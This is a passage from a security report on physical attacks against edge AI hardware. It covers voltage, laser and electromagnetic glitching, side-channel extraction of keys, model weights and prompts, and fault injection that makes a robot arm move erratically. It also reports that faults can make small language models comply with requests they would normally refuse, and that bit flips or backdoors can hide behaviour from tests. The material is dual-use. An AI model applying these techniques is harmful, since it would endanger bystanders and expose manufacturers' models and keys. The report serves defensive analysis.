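If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a success rate of 0.5 percent, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 99.3 percent chance of at least one success. The first success takes 1/p attempts on average, which is 200 at this rate.

The table applies the formula to published success rates. The RP2350 figure comes from *Glitching the Raspberry Pico with a Raspberry Pico*, in which mkesenheimer used a hobby tool.

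| Attack | Success per attempt | Average attempts needed | Attempts for a 99 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MediaTek tablet chip, voltage | About 20% | 5 | 21 |
| RP2350, voltage | 2.5% | 40 | 182 |
| MediaTek phone chip, electromagnetic, best case | 1% | 100 | 459 |
| MediaTek phone chip, electromagnetic, worst case | 0.1% | 1,000 | 4,603 |

At one attempt per second, the phone attack takes about 2 to 17 minutes on average. An attacker needs 8 to 77 minutes for a 99 percent chance of success. For the RP2350, mkesenheimer suggests that about 50 attempts are enough, but the formula gives only a 72 percent chance of success after 50 attempts.

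The number of glitch attempts per second can matter more than the success rate of each attempt. Bittner and colleagues compare a glitch that works 1 percent of the time and allows hundreds of attempts per second with one that works 10 percent of the time and allows three per second. The first succeeds about once a second even at 100 attempts per second, while the second takes more than three seconds on average to succeed.

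An attacker can repeat the fault on a captured device because each restart returns the chip to the same state. A failed fault usually causes a crash, a normal start or a rejected signature, and the attacker's equipment can then power-cycle the device and try again unattended. The attacker can also keep the device offline so that its owner does not notice the restarts.

A passer-by has less time, but at one attempt per second and a 0.5 percent success rate, five minutes of attempts would give a 78 percent chance of at least one success. This excludes the time needed to open the robot and connect the equipment, which could easily take longer than the attempts.

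A designer can increase the number of attempts an attacker needs by requiring several faults in the same start-up. If the code verifies the signature twice, and the attacker has an independent 0.5 percent chance of defeating each check, the combined chance is 0.0025 percent. The attacker then needs about 184,000 attempts for a 99 percent chance of success, which would take 51 hours at one per second. That would stop a passer-by, but a thief or an owner could leave the equipment running over a weekend. Careful tuning may also make each fault much more likely to succeed. Hextree's attack on the RP2350 needed two faults, but Raspberry Pi still describes it as reasonably reliable.

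The formula assumes that a failed attempt has no lasting effect, which is less true of laser attacks. Tangem's *Laser Fault Injection (LFI) Attacks Against Secure Elements* says that a failed shot can permanently destroy the chip. Tangem makes a cryptocurrency card that Ledger Donjon has attacked, so it has an interest in stressing the difficulty. But the risk of destroying the chip matters to a thief who wants the camera images from one particular robot, because the key to them may exist only in that chip. A thief who wants the model weights can buy another robot if the chip is destroyed.

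### How much skill and money an attack takes

Chip makers can reply that a success rate does not measure the preparation an attack requires. An attacker has to understand the start-up code, find a useful instruction and work out how to disturb it. Muench spent several months on the RP2350 and explored many dead ends. Bittner and colleagues relied partly on leaked source code for an earlier NVIDIA chip. An attacker has to repeat at least some of this work for each new type of chip, so a successful attack on one chip does not show that every other chip is equally easy to break.

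This protects against casual thieves, but attackers need to do the work only once per type of chip, not once per device. NCC Group published its attack program, and *Laser Fault Injection on a Budget* (courk, 2025), Courdesses's account of his RP2350 attack, includes the files for building his laser equipment. Later attackers who start from these results may need to adjust the settings for another board, but they already know which check to target and that a fault can defeat it.

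Software is also automating part of the search for a working fault. *GlitchLab* (2026) describes a program that adjusts the disturbance based on the chip's responses to earlier attempts. It found a working fault in every test on three boards of the same model, while the reference methods never got past the password check. *Hardware voltage glitching with success in seconds* (Laskov, 2026) reports that getting a wrong password accepted took 34 to 142 seconds. The target was a test board with a simple microcontroller. The program does not analyse a chip's start-up code, so it reduces the time spent tuning an attack more than the expertise needed to plan one.

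The other reply is that detectors force attackers to use laboratory equipment, and there is some evidence for this. Ledger Donjon's *Bypassing Tangem Card Security with a Laser Attack* reports that the team skipped the cheaper methods and started with a laser when it examined a certified secure element with active countermeasures. The attack on the improved RP2350 cost several hundred times as much as the equipment for the MediaTek tablet.

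Laser equipment is getting cheaper. Tom's Hardware puts commercial systems at up to $150,000 and simpler ones at about $10,000, and reports plans for a home-built version at around $500. *Fraktal Unveils a Low-Cost Open Source Raspberry Pi Pico-Powered Laser Fault Injection* describes another design that costs less than €500 and that its developers say can bypass firmware protection and authentication. Courdesses defeated the first RP2350 with a laser he built on a limited budget.

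It is uncertain whether such equipment would work against the improved RP2350. Ledger's $250,000 also covered the search for the right circuit, so an attacker who already knows where to aim may spend less. The destructive preparation is still an obstacle for a passer-by who has to return the robot in working order, but much less of one for a competitor who buys a robot to copy its model.

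## Can keys and model weights leak through power use and radio emissions?

Secret keys can leak through power use and radio emissions, even from chips that have passed the strictest security evaluations. Researchers have also recovered thousands of model weights from NVIDIA's small Jetson computers, but a language model has a billion weights or more. A language model's input and output text is easier to recover than its weights.

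### How a measurement reveals a secret

A chip represents each bit as a high or low voltage. Changing a bit moves a small electric charge, so the chip draws more current when many bits change at once. The current creates an electromagnetic field that a nearby probe can pick up. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) describes two common ways to predict the signal. The first counts the 1s in a value as it crosses a bus, and the second counts the bits that flip when a new value overwrites an old one.

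Suppose a chip multiplies a secret weight by inputs that the attacker knows, and its power use rises with the number of ones in the binary result. If the weight is 3, an input of 3 gives 9 (1001, two ones) and an input of 5 gives 15 (1111, four ones). If the weight is 5, the same inputs give 15 (four ones) and 25 (11001, three ones). So if the chip draws more power for the input 3 than for the input 5, the weight is 5 rather than 3. A real attack predicts the power use for every plausible weight and picks the weight whose predictions best match many measurements.

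A single measurement is usually too noisy to be useful, because the rest of the chip is also working. Averaging n measurements reduces random noise by a factor of √n. If the noise is 100 times larger than the difference the attacker is looking for, 10,000 measurements make the two equal, and a million reduce the noise to a tenth of the difference. For the same reason, an attacker can offset a defence that makes the signal ten times weaker by taking 100 times as many measurements.

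A TEE's isolation does not prevent this kind of leakage, because the secure world's computations still draw current and emit an electromagnetic field. Memory encryption does not help either, because the processor has to decrypt the data before using them. *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* explains that the minimum requirements of GlobalPlatform, whose specifications many phone TEEs follow, do not cover attackers with specialized test equipment. Some TEEs may have countermeasures beyond that minimum.

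### Keys

Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab extracted a signing key from a certified Infineon secure element in an attack called EUCLEAK. The chip is in the YubiKey 5, a small device used to sign in to websites. Roche first worked out how Infineon's code operated on a similar chip that he could program himself. According to NinjaLab, an attacker can make a working copy of the device after a few minutes of measurements close to the chip. The attack requires expensive equipment, custom software and technical skill.

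The chip signs with ECDSA, a widely used signature method. For each signature, it picks a new secret number k and computes

s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n

Anyone who learns k for one signature can calculate the private key d = (s·k − h)·r⁻¹ mod n, where h is a hash of the message, n is a public constant, and r and s form the signature. The time Infineon's code took to compute an inverse depended on the secret data, and the chip's emissions revealed this variation.

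The flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 certification evaluations at the highest level. NinjaLab also found it in newer Infineon chips, including a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which often holds a computer's attestation key. If the delivery robot kept its attestation key in an affected chip, the robot's owner might be able to copy the key and impersonate the robot. NinjaLab did not test the attack on products such as cars or smart-home devices. Kondziela (2025) reports in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* that Infineon patched the flaw quickly. YubiKeys with firmware 5.7 or later are not vulnerable.

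A similar problem appeared in another company's TPMs in May 2026. MITRE's *CVE-2026-6923* (2026) records that an attacker with physical access can extract a key used for ECDH, a method for two parties to agree on a shared secret, from Nuvoton's NPCT7xx chips. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-6923* (2026) lists a firmware fix and a severity score of 3.8 out of 10. The score is low partly because the attacker needs physical access, which a robot's owner already has. But the attack is also complex and requires high privileges on the device.

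Keys that ordinary processors handle in software are also at risk. *Breaking ECDSA with Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks* (2025) reports weaknesses in ECDSA software on modern smartphones and calls for independently certified secure elements in all smartphones. EUCLEAK is a reason to be cautious about relying on certification, but it does not show that ordinary processors are safer.

### What researchers have recovered from models

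A model is a much larger target than a key. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026) contrasts short, fixed-length cryptographic keys with neural networks that have millions or billions of parameters. Attacks on models therefore range from recovering a network's general structure to recovering individual weights.

*CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024) used emissions and timing to identify the architecture of image-recognition networks. TPUXtract (2025) recovered the type, size and other settings of a network's layers from Google's Edge TPU, a small AI accelerator. Neither attack recovered the weights. The architecture is less secret if a robot maker has adapted a public model, but an attacker needs to know it before trying to extract the weights.

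BarraCUDA extracted model weights from two NVIDIA Jetson computers. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov et al., 2026) later attacked the Tensor Cores, the specialized circuits that modern NVIDIA GPUs use for most AI work, and also looked for signs of a language model's weights from a distance. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (Alhalawani, Acar et al., 2026) recovered the text that a language model was processing.

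| Attack | Hardware | What it recovered | Measurements | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BarraCUDA | Jetson Nano | 9,564 parameters from two layers of an image model | Up to 20 million | Opened device, known inputs |
| BarraCUDA | Jetson Orin Nano | 316 weights from one layer of the same model | Up to 3 million | Opened device, inputs the attacker can choose |
| Kraken, close range | Jetson Orin Nano | All 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer test network | About 100,000 on average | Probe close to the chip, chosen inputs |
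| Kraken, at a distance | RTX 4090, a desktop GPU | Partial information about single weights of a language model with a billion parameters | 2 million | Antenna a meter away, most neighboring weights already known |
| Alhalawani and colleagues | Raspberry Pi 5 | Words and prompts from a language model with a billion parameters, but no weights | One per word, after extensive training | Probe close to the chip |

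BarraCUDA exploits the way a GPU computes a layer's outputs. Each output is a sum of inputs multiplied by weights, which the GPU adds up in steps. The attacker first practises on an identical computer to learn when each partial sum leaks. Knowing the inputs and the first weight, the attacker can then predict the next partial sum for each possible second weight, compare the predictions with the measurements to identify the right one, and repeat this for the layer's remaining weights.

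Collecting the measurements on the Jetson Nano took ten days, and aligning them took another day or two. Extracting each weight then took about six minutes of computation. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and recommended following guidelines to prevent physical access and information leakage. A robot's maker cannot follow that advice once it has sold the robot.

Kraken needs fewer measurements because it uses more of the information in each one. A GPU runs threads in groups of 32, and many of them multiply the same weight by different inputs at the same time. BarraCUDA predicted the activity of one thread and treated the others as noise, whereas Kraken adds up the predictions for all the threads that use the same weight. It can also combine several moments when the GPU reuses that weight. Using three such moments, it recovered one weight from little more than 10,000 measurements. The researchers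 simplified the task by setting most inputs to zero, so that each result depended on one unknown weight.

### How far this is from a language model

At six minutes per weight, extracting a billion weights would take about 11,400 years on one machine. The work is easy to divide, so 10,000 machines could finish in a little over a year. These times are underestimates, because a language model's weights are harder to extract than those in BarraCUDA's small layers.

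Language models convert each word into a fixed list of numbers, so an attacker can't simply set most of the inputs to zero. Horvath and colleagues estimate that finding one weight could require searching up to 2^44 possibilities, compared with about 35,000 in BarraCUDA's attack on the Jetson Nano. Even that search would work only if the attacker could hold the rest of the sum constant, which might require laser faults. They left the alternative, attacking the individual multiplications inside the Tensor Cores, for future work. A larger GPU would also have more processing units to measure, possibly with several probes.

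Their experiment at a distance avoided most of this difficulty by assuming that they knew seven of the eight weights in a sum. They looked for the last among 5,106 candidates. The correct value ranked first in one test, fifth in another and twelfth in a third. This shows that a language model's weights can affect emissions measured a meter away through glass, but the researchers say that exploiting the leak is not yet practical.

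A thief needs to extract fewer weights if the model is adapted from a public one. A common method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to an original weight matrix. For a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 numbers, a rank-8 adaptation has 32,768 new numbers, compared with about 4.2 million in the full matrix. At BarraCUDA's rate, extracting the new numbers would take about 137 days on one machine, compared with 48 years for the full matrix. None of these experiments has shown that the method works on a language model, but LoRA removes much of the protection that comes from the model's size.

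The key that decrypts the stored model is even smaller, so an attacker has less to recover, and the manufacturer should protect it at least as well as the running model. The public-key circuits in Apple's Secure Enclave include countermeasures against power analysis, though Apple does not disclose how they work.

### Words and prompts

The text in a running language model leaks more readily than the weights, because an attacker only has to distinguish between possible words. To produce a word, the model summarizes the preceding text in a list of numbers called the hidden state, then multiplies this list by a large table to score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. Alhalawani and colleagues found that this multiplication gives off a recognizable signal.

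Researchers ran Llama 3.2 1B, a public model, on the main processor of a Raspberry Pi 5. A neural network trained on labeled measurements could identify with 97.2 percent accuracy which of 50 medical and privacy-related words the model had produced. With 250 training measurements per word, accuracy was already 89 percent. The attacker can take the training measurements on a separate device of the same kind.

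A second method estimates the hidden state and uses the model's public table to rank all 128,256 vocabulary entries. For words in the training set, its first guess was right 94.3 percent of the time. For words outside the training set, the best version ranked the correct answer in its first 100 guesses 67 percent of the time, but never in the first five. An attacker would therefore often learn the topic rather than the exact word. When the answer was "clinic", an earlier version guessed words such as "doctor" and "patient".

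The researchers also reconstructed prompts from the estimated hidden state. The reconstructed prompts contained the secret word in 88.7 percent of 1,024 tests. But every original prompt asked the model to say "hello" followed by one word, so these tests do not show that an attacker could recover an agent's long system prompt or a full conversation.

The researchers also made the attack easier by fixing the processor's speed, using an electrical signal to mark the right part of each measurement, and testing on measurements from the same collection they had trained on. They argue that an attacker could manage without these advantages by using more varied training data and better equipment. They did not test a GPU, which the delivery robot would use for most of its model. Secret weights would also make the second method harder, because it relies on the model's table.

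### What the defenses cost

A metal enclosure weakens the emissions that reach an antenna across the room, but it does much less against an owner who can remove it and put a probe next to the chip. Defending against that attacker requires changing the computation.

Masking splits a secret value into random parts. In 8-bit arithmetic, which wraps around at 256, a weight of 6 could become 200 and 62. To multiply it by 3, the chip multiplies each part separately and gets 88 and 186, which add up to 18 after wrapping around. Because the chip picks new parts each time, measuring one of them reveals nothing about the weight. An attacker can still combine measurements of both parts, but this usually takes many more measurements.

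Additions and multiplications by a known number are easy to mask. A neural network's activation functions are harder because they may depend on whether the whole value is positive. Oesch and colleagues stress that masking has to cover these functions and memory transfers as well as the multiplications. They cite masked designs whose area-delay product, the chip area multiplied by the computing time, was 4.7 to 5.4 times that of unprotected versions.

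Such overhead may be acceptable for the small circuit that handles a key, but is much harder to accept for a robot that already needs its whole GPU to run its model. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier survey found masking computationally infeasible for AI on microcontrollers.

Shuffling adds less overhead. The chip performs the same operations in a random order, so the attacker doesn't know which weight a given part of the measurement belongs to. If it shuffles eight operations, the signal at any one moment becomes about eight times weaker, and a simple attack needs about 64 times as many measurements. But the order can leak too. Oesch and colleagues cite BlackJack and a later attack that recovered the order from side-channel measurements. The random-number generator and the code that sets the order therefore need protection.

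Defenses such as masking and shuffling are difficult to add to a finished accelerator. *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) explains that Google's Edge TPU has no instructions for masking and does not support decisions at run time. Shuffling also assumes that operations happen one after another, whereas the TPU performs many at once. The paper instead builds the defense into the model's training.

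The method trains several versions of each layer that work in any combination, and a term in the training objective encourages the versions to differ. For each run, the device picks one version of each layer at random. Three versions of each of ten layers give 59,049 possible combinations. The TPU cannot choose between versions directly, so it multiplies the selected version by 1 and the others by 0, then adds them up. For convolutional layers, which are common in image models, it must first compute the output of every version, so the amount of computation grows with the number of versions.

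A statistical test for leakage compared runs on a fixed input with runs on random inputs, and a score above 4.5 counted as detectable leakage. The most varied configuration stayed below this threshold for most of the network, and accuracy changed by less than 1 percent. This result is useful for devices already on sale, but it does not prove the weights are safe. The score tends to grow with the square root of the number of measurements, so a small remaining leak can become detectable in a longer test. Convolutional layers also process every version in each run, so an attacker who can recover the order of the versions may be able to separate them again.

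### Rearranging weights without changing the model

Another approach changes the weights but keeps the model's output the same. It works with ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive numbers unchanged. A neuron's result can be multiplied by a positive number before ReLU if the next layer divides by the same number. The neurons can also be reordered, as long as the next layer uses the same order.

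The following example has two neurons and an input x. The transformed version swaps the neurons, then multiplies the new first neuron by 2 and the new second neuron by 4.

| | Original | Transformed |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron | ReLU(3x + 1) | ReLU(−2x + 10) |
| Second neuron | ReLU(−x + 5) | ReLU(12x + 4) |
| Output | 2 × first + 4 × second | 2 × first + 0.5 × second |
| Output for x = 2 | 2 × 7 + 4 × 3 = 26 | 2 × 6 + 0.5 × 28 = 26 |
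| Output for x = 6 | 2 × 19 + 4 × 0 = 38 | 2 × 0 + 0.5 × 76 = 38 |

A layer computes h = ReLU(Wx + b) and the next computes z = Vh + c. Replacing W with DPW, b with DPb and V with VPᵀD⁻¹ leaves z unchanged, where P is a matrix that reorders the neurons and D is a diagonal matrix of positive scaling factors.

Oesch and colleagues propose choosing a new P and D every time the device starts, or even for every run. This makes averaging harder because the attacker no longer measures the same numbers each time. If the weights change only at start-up, an owner can leave the robot on and collect days of measurements on the same weights. Changing them for every run prevents this but requires more computation and storage.

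The transformation leaves some information about the weights exposed, because positive scaling preserves their signs and a neuron that outputs 0 in the original model also outputs 0 in the transformed one. A thief who recovers all the transformed weights has a working copy of the model, even without the originals. The method also doesn't stop attackers from copying the model's behavior through repeated queries or finding inputs that fool it, because the transformed model gives the same answers as the original.

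It is also hard to apply to many current models. Scaling can cause rounding errors or overflow in models that store weights as small integers. Scaling also does not work with GELU, a smooth activation function common in language models, although reordering the neurons does. Changing the weights changes their hash, so an integrity check would have to approve the original model and the code that transforms it, rather than compare the hash of the running weights with one expected value. Oesch and colleagues leave open whether the method makes theft harder than masking and shuffling already do.

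## Can a hardware fault change what a running agent does?

A hardware fault can corrupt the model a robot is running while leaving every file on the robot intact. In *FATCAT* (November 2026), Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues reported that electromagnetic pulses had corrupted the model controlling a robot arm, and that in some tests the arm then made large, abrupt movements. The same group had earlier extracted model weights from Jetson computers. The newer attack endangers people near the robot, even though it steals no weights or keys.

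### Correct files, wrong model

*SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a root of trust can authenticate a model when it loads but cannot guarantee the model's integrity while it runs. The robot arm's software copied the weights into GPU memory once, at start-up, and used that copy for every later decision.

If a pulse disturbed this copying on the delivery robot, the robot would run on wrong weights until its next restart. Its attestation report would look normal, because the device had already hashed the intact files.

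Horvath and colleagues assumed a device that starts only authenticated software, protects the stored weights against changes and has no open debug ports. The attacker can't log in, but has physical access and can remove the heatsink or the enclosure. The attack doesn't alter the boot chain or the stored model.

### The robot arm

The arm had six joints and two cameras, and it had to put a red cube in a box. A Jetson Orin Nano ran SmolVLA, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into motor commands. The model planned 50 steps at a time, and the software requested a new plan about every 0.6 seconds. The researchers disturbed only the computer, to test whether a corrupted model alone could cause unsafe motion. They compared each plan with the one the intact model would have made from the same images.

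A pulse during a computation corrupted a single plan. In the most affected series of tests, 10.6 percent of pulses produced erratic plans, with large jumps or positions outside the joint limits. A few plans differed from the correct one by more than 100 degrees. The arm carried these out in less than a second, once driving its shoulder into the end stop and once lunging toward a hand that was reaching into the box. The next correct plans brought it back within about two seconds, and nothing broke.

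A pulse during loading had a lasting effect, leaving corrupted weights in 17 percent of 163 loads. Another 1.2 percent crashed. The table sorts the corrupted loads by the worst plan each one led to in eight recorded situations. The simulation replaced one 16-byte block of stored weights with random data.

| Result | Physical faults, share of corrupted loads | Simulated faults |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid numbers | 59% | 47% |
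| Erratic plan | 33% | 35% |
| Wrong plan that looks ordinary | 0% | 0.7% |
| Small change | 8% | 17% |

The arm's stock software stops when a plan contains an invalid number (a result the computer cannot represent as an ordinary number), so more than half of the corrupted loads would only have stopped the arm. For the experiments, the researchers changed the software to discard such a plan and continue with the previous one.

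Only about nine loads, or about one in 18, were erratic, so the true rate could be quite different. The simulation supports the general pattern, but it predicts planned motion and involved no moving arm.

The damage was severe because the Jetson's memory encryption, which lacks an integrity check, turns a disturbed block into random data. In one case, 16 weights that had been smaller than 0.05 became values such as −7,756 and 3,672. Without encryption, a pulse might damage fewer bytes and produce fewer invalid numbers, so more of the wrong plans could pass the software's check. The researchers left tests on unencrypted memory for future work.

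The study also found that hardware faults can make small language models on the Jetson Orin Nano and AGX Thor comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse.

Horvath and colleagues say a simple setup costs under $1,000 and confirmed that such equipment also causes faults on the Orin Nano. They describe an attacker who briefly holds a small probe next to an unattended robot, but their tests used a developer kit with its heatsink removed. A restart also reloads the correct weights, so a saboteur would have to put the robot back together without switching it off, or leave a device inside that repeats the fault. NVIDIA acknowledged the researchers' report in October 2026.

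### What the attacker has to know

Other work from 2026 makes very different assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and some of it involves no physical fault at all.

| Work | How the fault occurred | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Horvath and colleagues | Physically, on the computer running the model | Access to the chip. They used public models and did not try to find sensitive parts of a secret one |
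| Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026), in *The Weight of a Bit* | Physically, on a memory chip | Access to the memory, but no knowledge of the model |
| Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* | Physically, on a microcontroller | A chance to alter the model before delivery, and an identical board for practice |
| Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* | Software changed the weights | All the weights |
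| Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FlipVLA* | Software changed the weights, in simulated tasks | The full model and examples of what its camera sees |

The harm from random damage depends on how a model stores its weights. Breier and colleagues pulsed a chip that held the weights of image classifiers, then ran the damaged models on an undisturbed desktop GPU. One pulse changed about 6 to 7.5 percent of the bits. Models with floating-point weights became almost useless, because flipping the highest bit of a floating-point number's exponent can turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. An 8-bit integer can't exceed 127, and the 8-bit version of one larger model still classified about 70 percent of the images correctly, roughly as many as without a fault.

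Gao and colleagues found similar resistance in vision-language-action models. In a simulated task, 300 random bit flips in a model's 8-bit weights lowered its success rate from 88 to 80 percent, but three flips chosen with full knowledge of the weights lowered it to zero. Integer weights thus offer some protection against an undirected pulse, but little against an attacker who can choose the bits. The model on Horvath and colleagues' arm used 16-bit floating-point weights, so the arm might have moved less violently with integer weights.

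Gao and colleagues tested a model on a real robot arm after writing in changes equivalent to 100 chosen bit flips. The altered model failed all 20 trials, whereas the intact model succeeded in 14 and a version with random flips succeeded in 16. The researchers don't claim that a physical attacker could cause that many chosen flips.

Keeping the weights secret makes it harder to choose which bits to flip, but doesn't rule out an attack. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) presents one such attack, CoarseHammer. It uses Rowhammer, a technique in which software flips bits by repeatedly accessing neighboring rows of memory.

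Zhao and colleagues used 68 bit flips to make a simulated robot fail only when a particular object was in view. The attack worked in at least 90 percent of cases and barely affected the robot's behavior in other scenes, so an ordinary test run would not reveal it. Gao and colleagues tried to build a similar hidden trigger but failed.

Hommes and colleagues hid a backdoor in a model, then used a physical fault to activate it. When the fault had the intended effect, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer in at least 95 percent of tests on two small image tasks. Checking the weights does not prevent this attack if the manufacturer has signed the altered model.

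### Rechecking the weights

Horvath and colleagues recommend periodically hashing the weights in memory and comparing the result with a trusted value. The device has to hash the copy it uses for inference. On the arm, the weights were corrupted on their way into GPU memory, so a hash of the stored file would still have matched. *Sentry* (2025) hashes the weights after they reach GPU memory. If the software converts the weights while loading them, the trusted value has to be computed from the converted version.

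A check after loading and before the motors receive power would have caught every corrupted load in the arm experiments, but it would not catch later changes. In *BridgeHammer*, Wang, Roy and Fei (2026) used Rowhammer to alter weights after the software had loaded them into the memory that a PC's processor shares with its built-in GPU. A robot therefore needs to repeat the check while it runs.

Checking a model's weights for faults need not be slow. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports less than a millisecond per gigabyte. A robot's memory may be slower, but a full check reads each weight once, which is about as much memory traffic as a language model needs to produce one word. Checking after every hundred words would therefore add roughly 1 percent to the model's memory traffic. But a robot arm can carry out a bad plan in under a second,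 so periodic checks shorten the period of danger without preventing the first wrong movement.

A pulse that corrupts the weights is unlikely to also make their comparison with the trusted hash succeed. An attacker would need another fault during that comparison, and again at every later check. The TEE is a good place to store the trusted hash and run the comparison, but it is still part of the chip that the attacker is disturbing.

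Hashing the weights also leaves the KV cache unprotected. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes hashing each finished block of the cache and checking the hash before every reuse. If it doesn't match, the software discards the block and recomputes it.

*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) tests the whole model. Before releasing each answer, the software runs a fixed input through the model and compares an internal result with a stored reference. This detected more than 94 percent of single flipped bits and nearly all multiple flips, and typically slowed the model by 1 to 7.7 percent. It can also reveal lasting faults in caches and arithmetic circuits, which a hash of the weights would miss. But it may miss a brief fault that corrupts the real answer and disappears before the test runs.

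SILK checks weights, intermediate results and the KV cache as the chip reads them, and holds back outputs until the checks finish. For one small language model, reading the weights took only 0.41 percent longer. SILK's threat model treats everything on the chip as trusted and excludes physical attacks, so SILK gives no assurance against a pulse that disturbs the arithmetic or the checking circuit.

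### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with the data. The most common kind corrects one wrong bit in a block and detects two, as *Cerberus* (2026) explains. The Jetson Orin Nano lacks this memory. Only the industrial version of the AGX Orin has it, according to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *ECC on Jetson Orin Nano*. According to NVIDIA's *DRAM-ECC (Thor)*, the IGX Thor, which is related to the delivery robot's computer, stores 2 bytes of check data for every 32 bytes of data, corrects single errors and restarts after a double error.

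Manufacturers also have to make sure memory error correction is on. NVIDIA's *DRAM Error-Correcting Code* lists it as enabled by default in production safety builds for one of the company's vehicle computers, and disabled in non-safety builds.

Horvath and colleagues warn that a concentrated pulse often damages several bits close together, which can defeat error-correcting memory. Three wrong bits can produce the same pattern of failed checks as one wrong bit somewhere else. The memory then "corrects" a bit that was right and reports success. *GPUThor* (2026) reports one such miscorrection on an NVIDIA workstation GPU, alongside 94 errors that the memory detected but could not correct. Software caused these errors, but the memory would respond the same way to a physical fault that produced the same pattern.

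The risk depends on the error-correcting code. *RangeGuard* (2026) describes GPUs with 16 check bits for every 256 bits of data. The check bits allow 2¹⁶ = 65,536 patterns, 272 of which indicate a single wrong bit. If a larger error produces a random pattern, the memory treats it as a correctable single-bit error in 272/65,536, or about 0.4 percent, of cases and detects it in the other 99.6 percent.

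*GPUThor* instead infers that NVIDIA uses two codes, each with 8 check bits for 16 bytes of data. Each code would then have only 256 patterns, 136 of which would have to indicate a single wrong bit, so random damage could pass as correctable about half the time. NVIDIA does not disclose the code, so a robot maker should not count on the 99.6 percent.

Other codes treat a group of neighboring bits as one symbol and can correct any damage within it. They are better suited to clustered errors, but *RangeGuard* reports that they detect only 86.8 percent of errors that span several symbols. These codes don't help if the data are corrupted before the memory controller calculates the check bits, because the check bits then match the corrupted data.

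A device without error-correcting memory could use check bits in software. A conventional code adds about 11 percent to the size of an 8-bit model, while *SANAI* (2026) embeds the check bits in the model by slightly changing some of its weights.

### Repeating or checking the computation

Running the model twice and comparing the plans detects a pulse that corrupts only one run. If both runs read the same damaged weights, they produce the same wrong plan and the comparison misses the fault. Giving each run its own copy of the weights would solve this, but it doubles memory use as well as computation. Tahmasivand and colleagues consider full duplication impractical for large models.

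*On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes using checksums within the matrix multiplications, which adds much less overhead. Suppose a layer has the weights (1, 2) and (3, 4) and receives the input (5, 6).

- The outputs are 1·5 + 2·6 = 17 and 3·5 + 4·6 = 39, which add up to 56.
- The designer has already added up the weights in each column, which gives (4, 6).
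- The device computes 4·5 + 6·6 = 56, which matches the sum of the outputs.
- If a fault changes the weight 4 to 9, the second output becomes 69 and the outputs add up to 86, which no longer matches.

The check detects damaged weights as well as wrong arithmetic, as long as the column sums are intact. For a layer with 2,048 outputs, it adds the equivalent of one more output. The device has to tolerate small differences because of floating-point rounding, so it can miss small errors. A fault could also hit the comparison, but it would have to damage the result as well.

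*3D Guard-Layer* (Kurshan, Xie and Franzon, 2025) proposes stacking a separate monitoring layer on the AI chip, with backup models that can take over. The paper presents the layer's closeness to the main chip as an advantage for monitoring, but it is a weakness against physical faults, because a pulse that disturbs one layer may also reach the other.

### Limits outside the computer

Horvath and colleagues also suggest shielding the memory connections and adding sensors that reset the chip when they detect a pulse. But an owner can remove the shielding, and a sensor can miss a pulse, as the RP2350's glitch detectors did.

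An independent motion controller sits between the computer and the motors and enforces fixed limits on joint angles and speed, so it can block dangerous commands without checking whether the model is intact. The arm experiments suggest that this would work well against lasting faults. When Horvath and colleagues let the arm move under erratic policies, every plan contained a jump of more than 10 degrees between consecutive steps, and 83 percent of the plans left the joint limits. At 30 steps per second, such a jump is a speed of more than 300 degrees per second. A controller that rejected these jumps would have blocked every plan, although the researchers did not test one.

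Wrong plans that look ordinary would pass these limits. None of the lasting faults produced such a plan, but up to 7.2 percent of the pulses during a computation did, often changing the plan by more than 20 degrees. A change that large is enough to push the arm into someone's hand. Lower limits on speed and force would make such a collision less harmful but would also slow the robot.

The controller needs its own chip, power supply and position sensors. If the limits are a few lines of code on the Jetson, a pulse could corrupt them along with the model. The Thor chip has a Functional Safety Island, a section with its own firmware that handles memory errors, but it is on the same chip as the processor and GPU. An attacker could also disturb a separate controller, but would need a different attack for it and would have to make both faults take effect together.

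On the delivery robot, such a controller could cap the wheel speed and brake when a distance sensor detects an obstacle. It could not detect that a damaged model was steering the robot down the wrong street, or across a road at walking pace against a red light.

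## Which hardware protections exist for devices in the field?

Manufacturers can protect a device at every level, from fuses inside the processor to a casing that erases keys when someone opens it. Most of these protections work best for small secrets such as keys. A large model must run on the main processor and GPU, so its weights are in a less protected part of the device while the agent is working.

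### Fuses and redundant bits

Engineers use a debug port to stop a processor and read its memory while they develop a product. An attacker with a cable could do the same, so manufacturers close the port before sale, usually by blowing a fuse. A fuse is a bit on the chip that can change from 0 to 1 but never back. According to NVIDIA's *Secure Boot*, a manufacturer can change the value of a group of fuses from 1 to 3 or 5, but not to 4, because that would require changing a bit from 1 back to 0.

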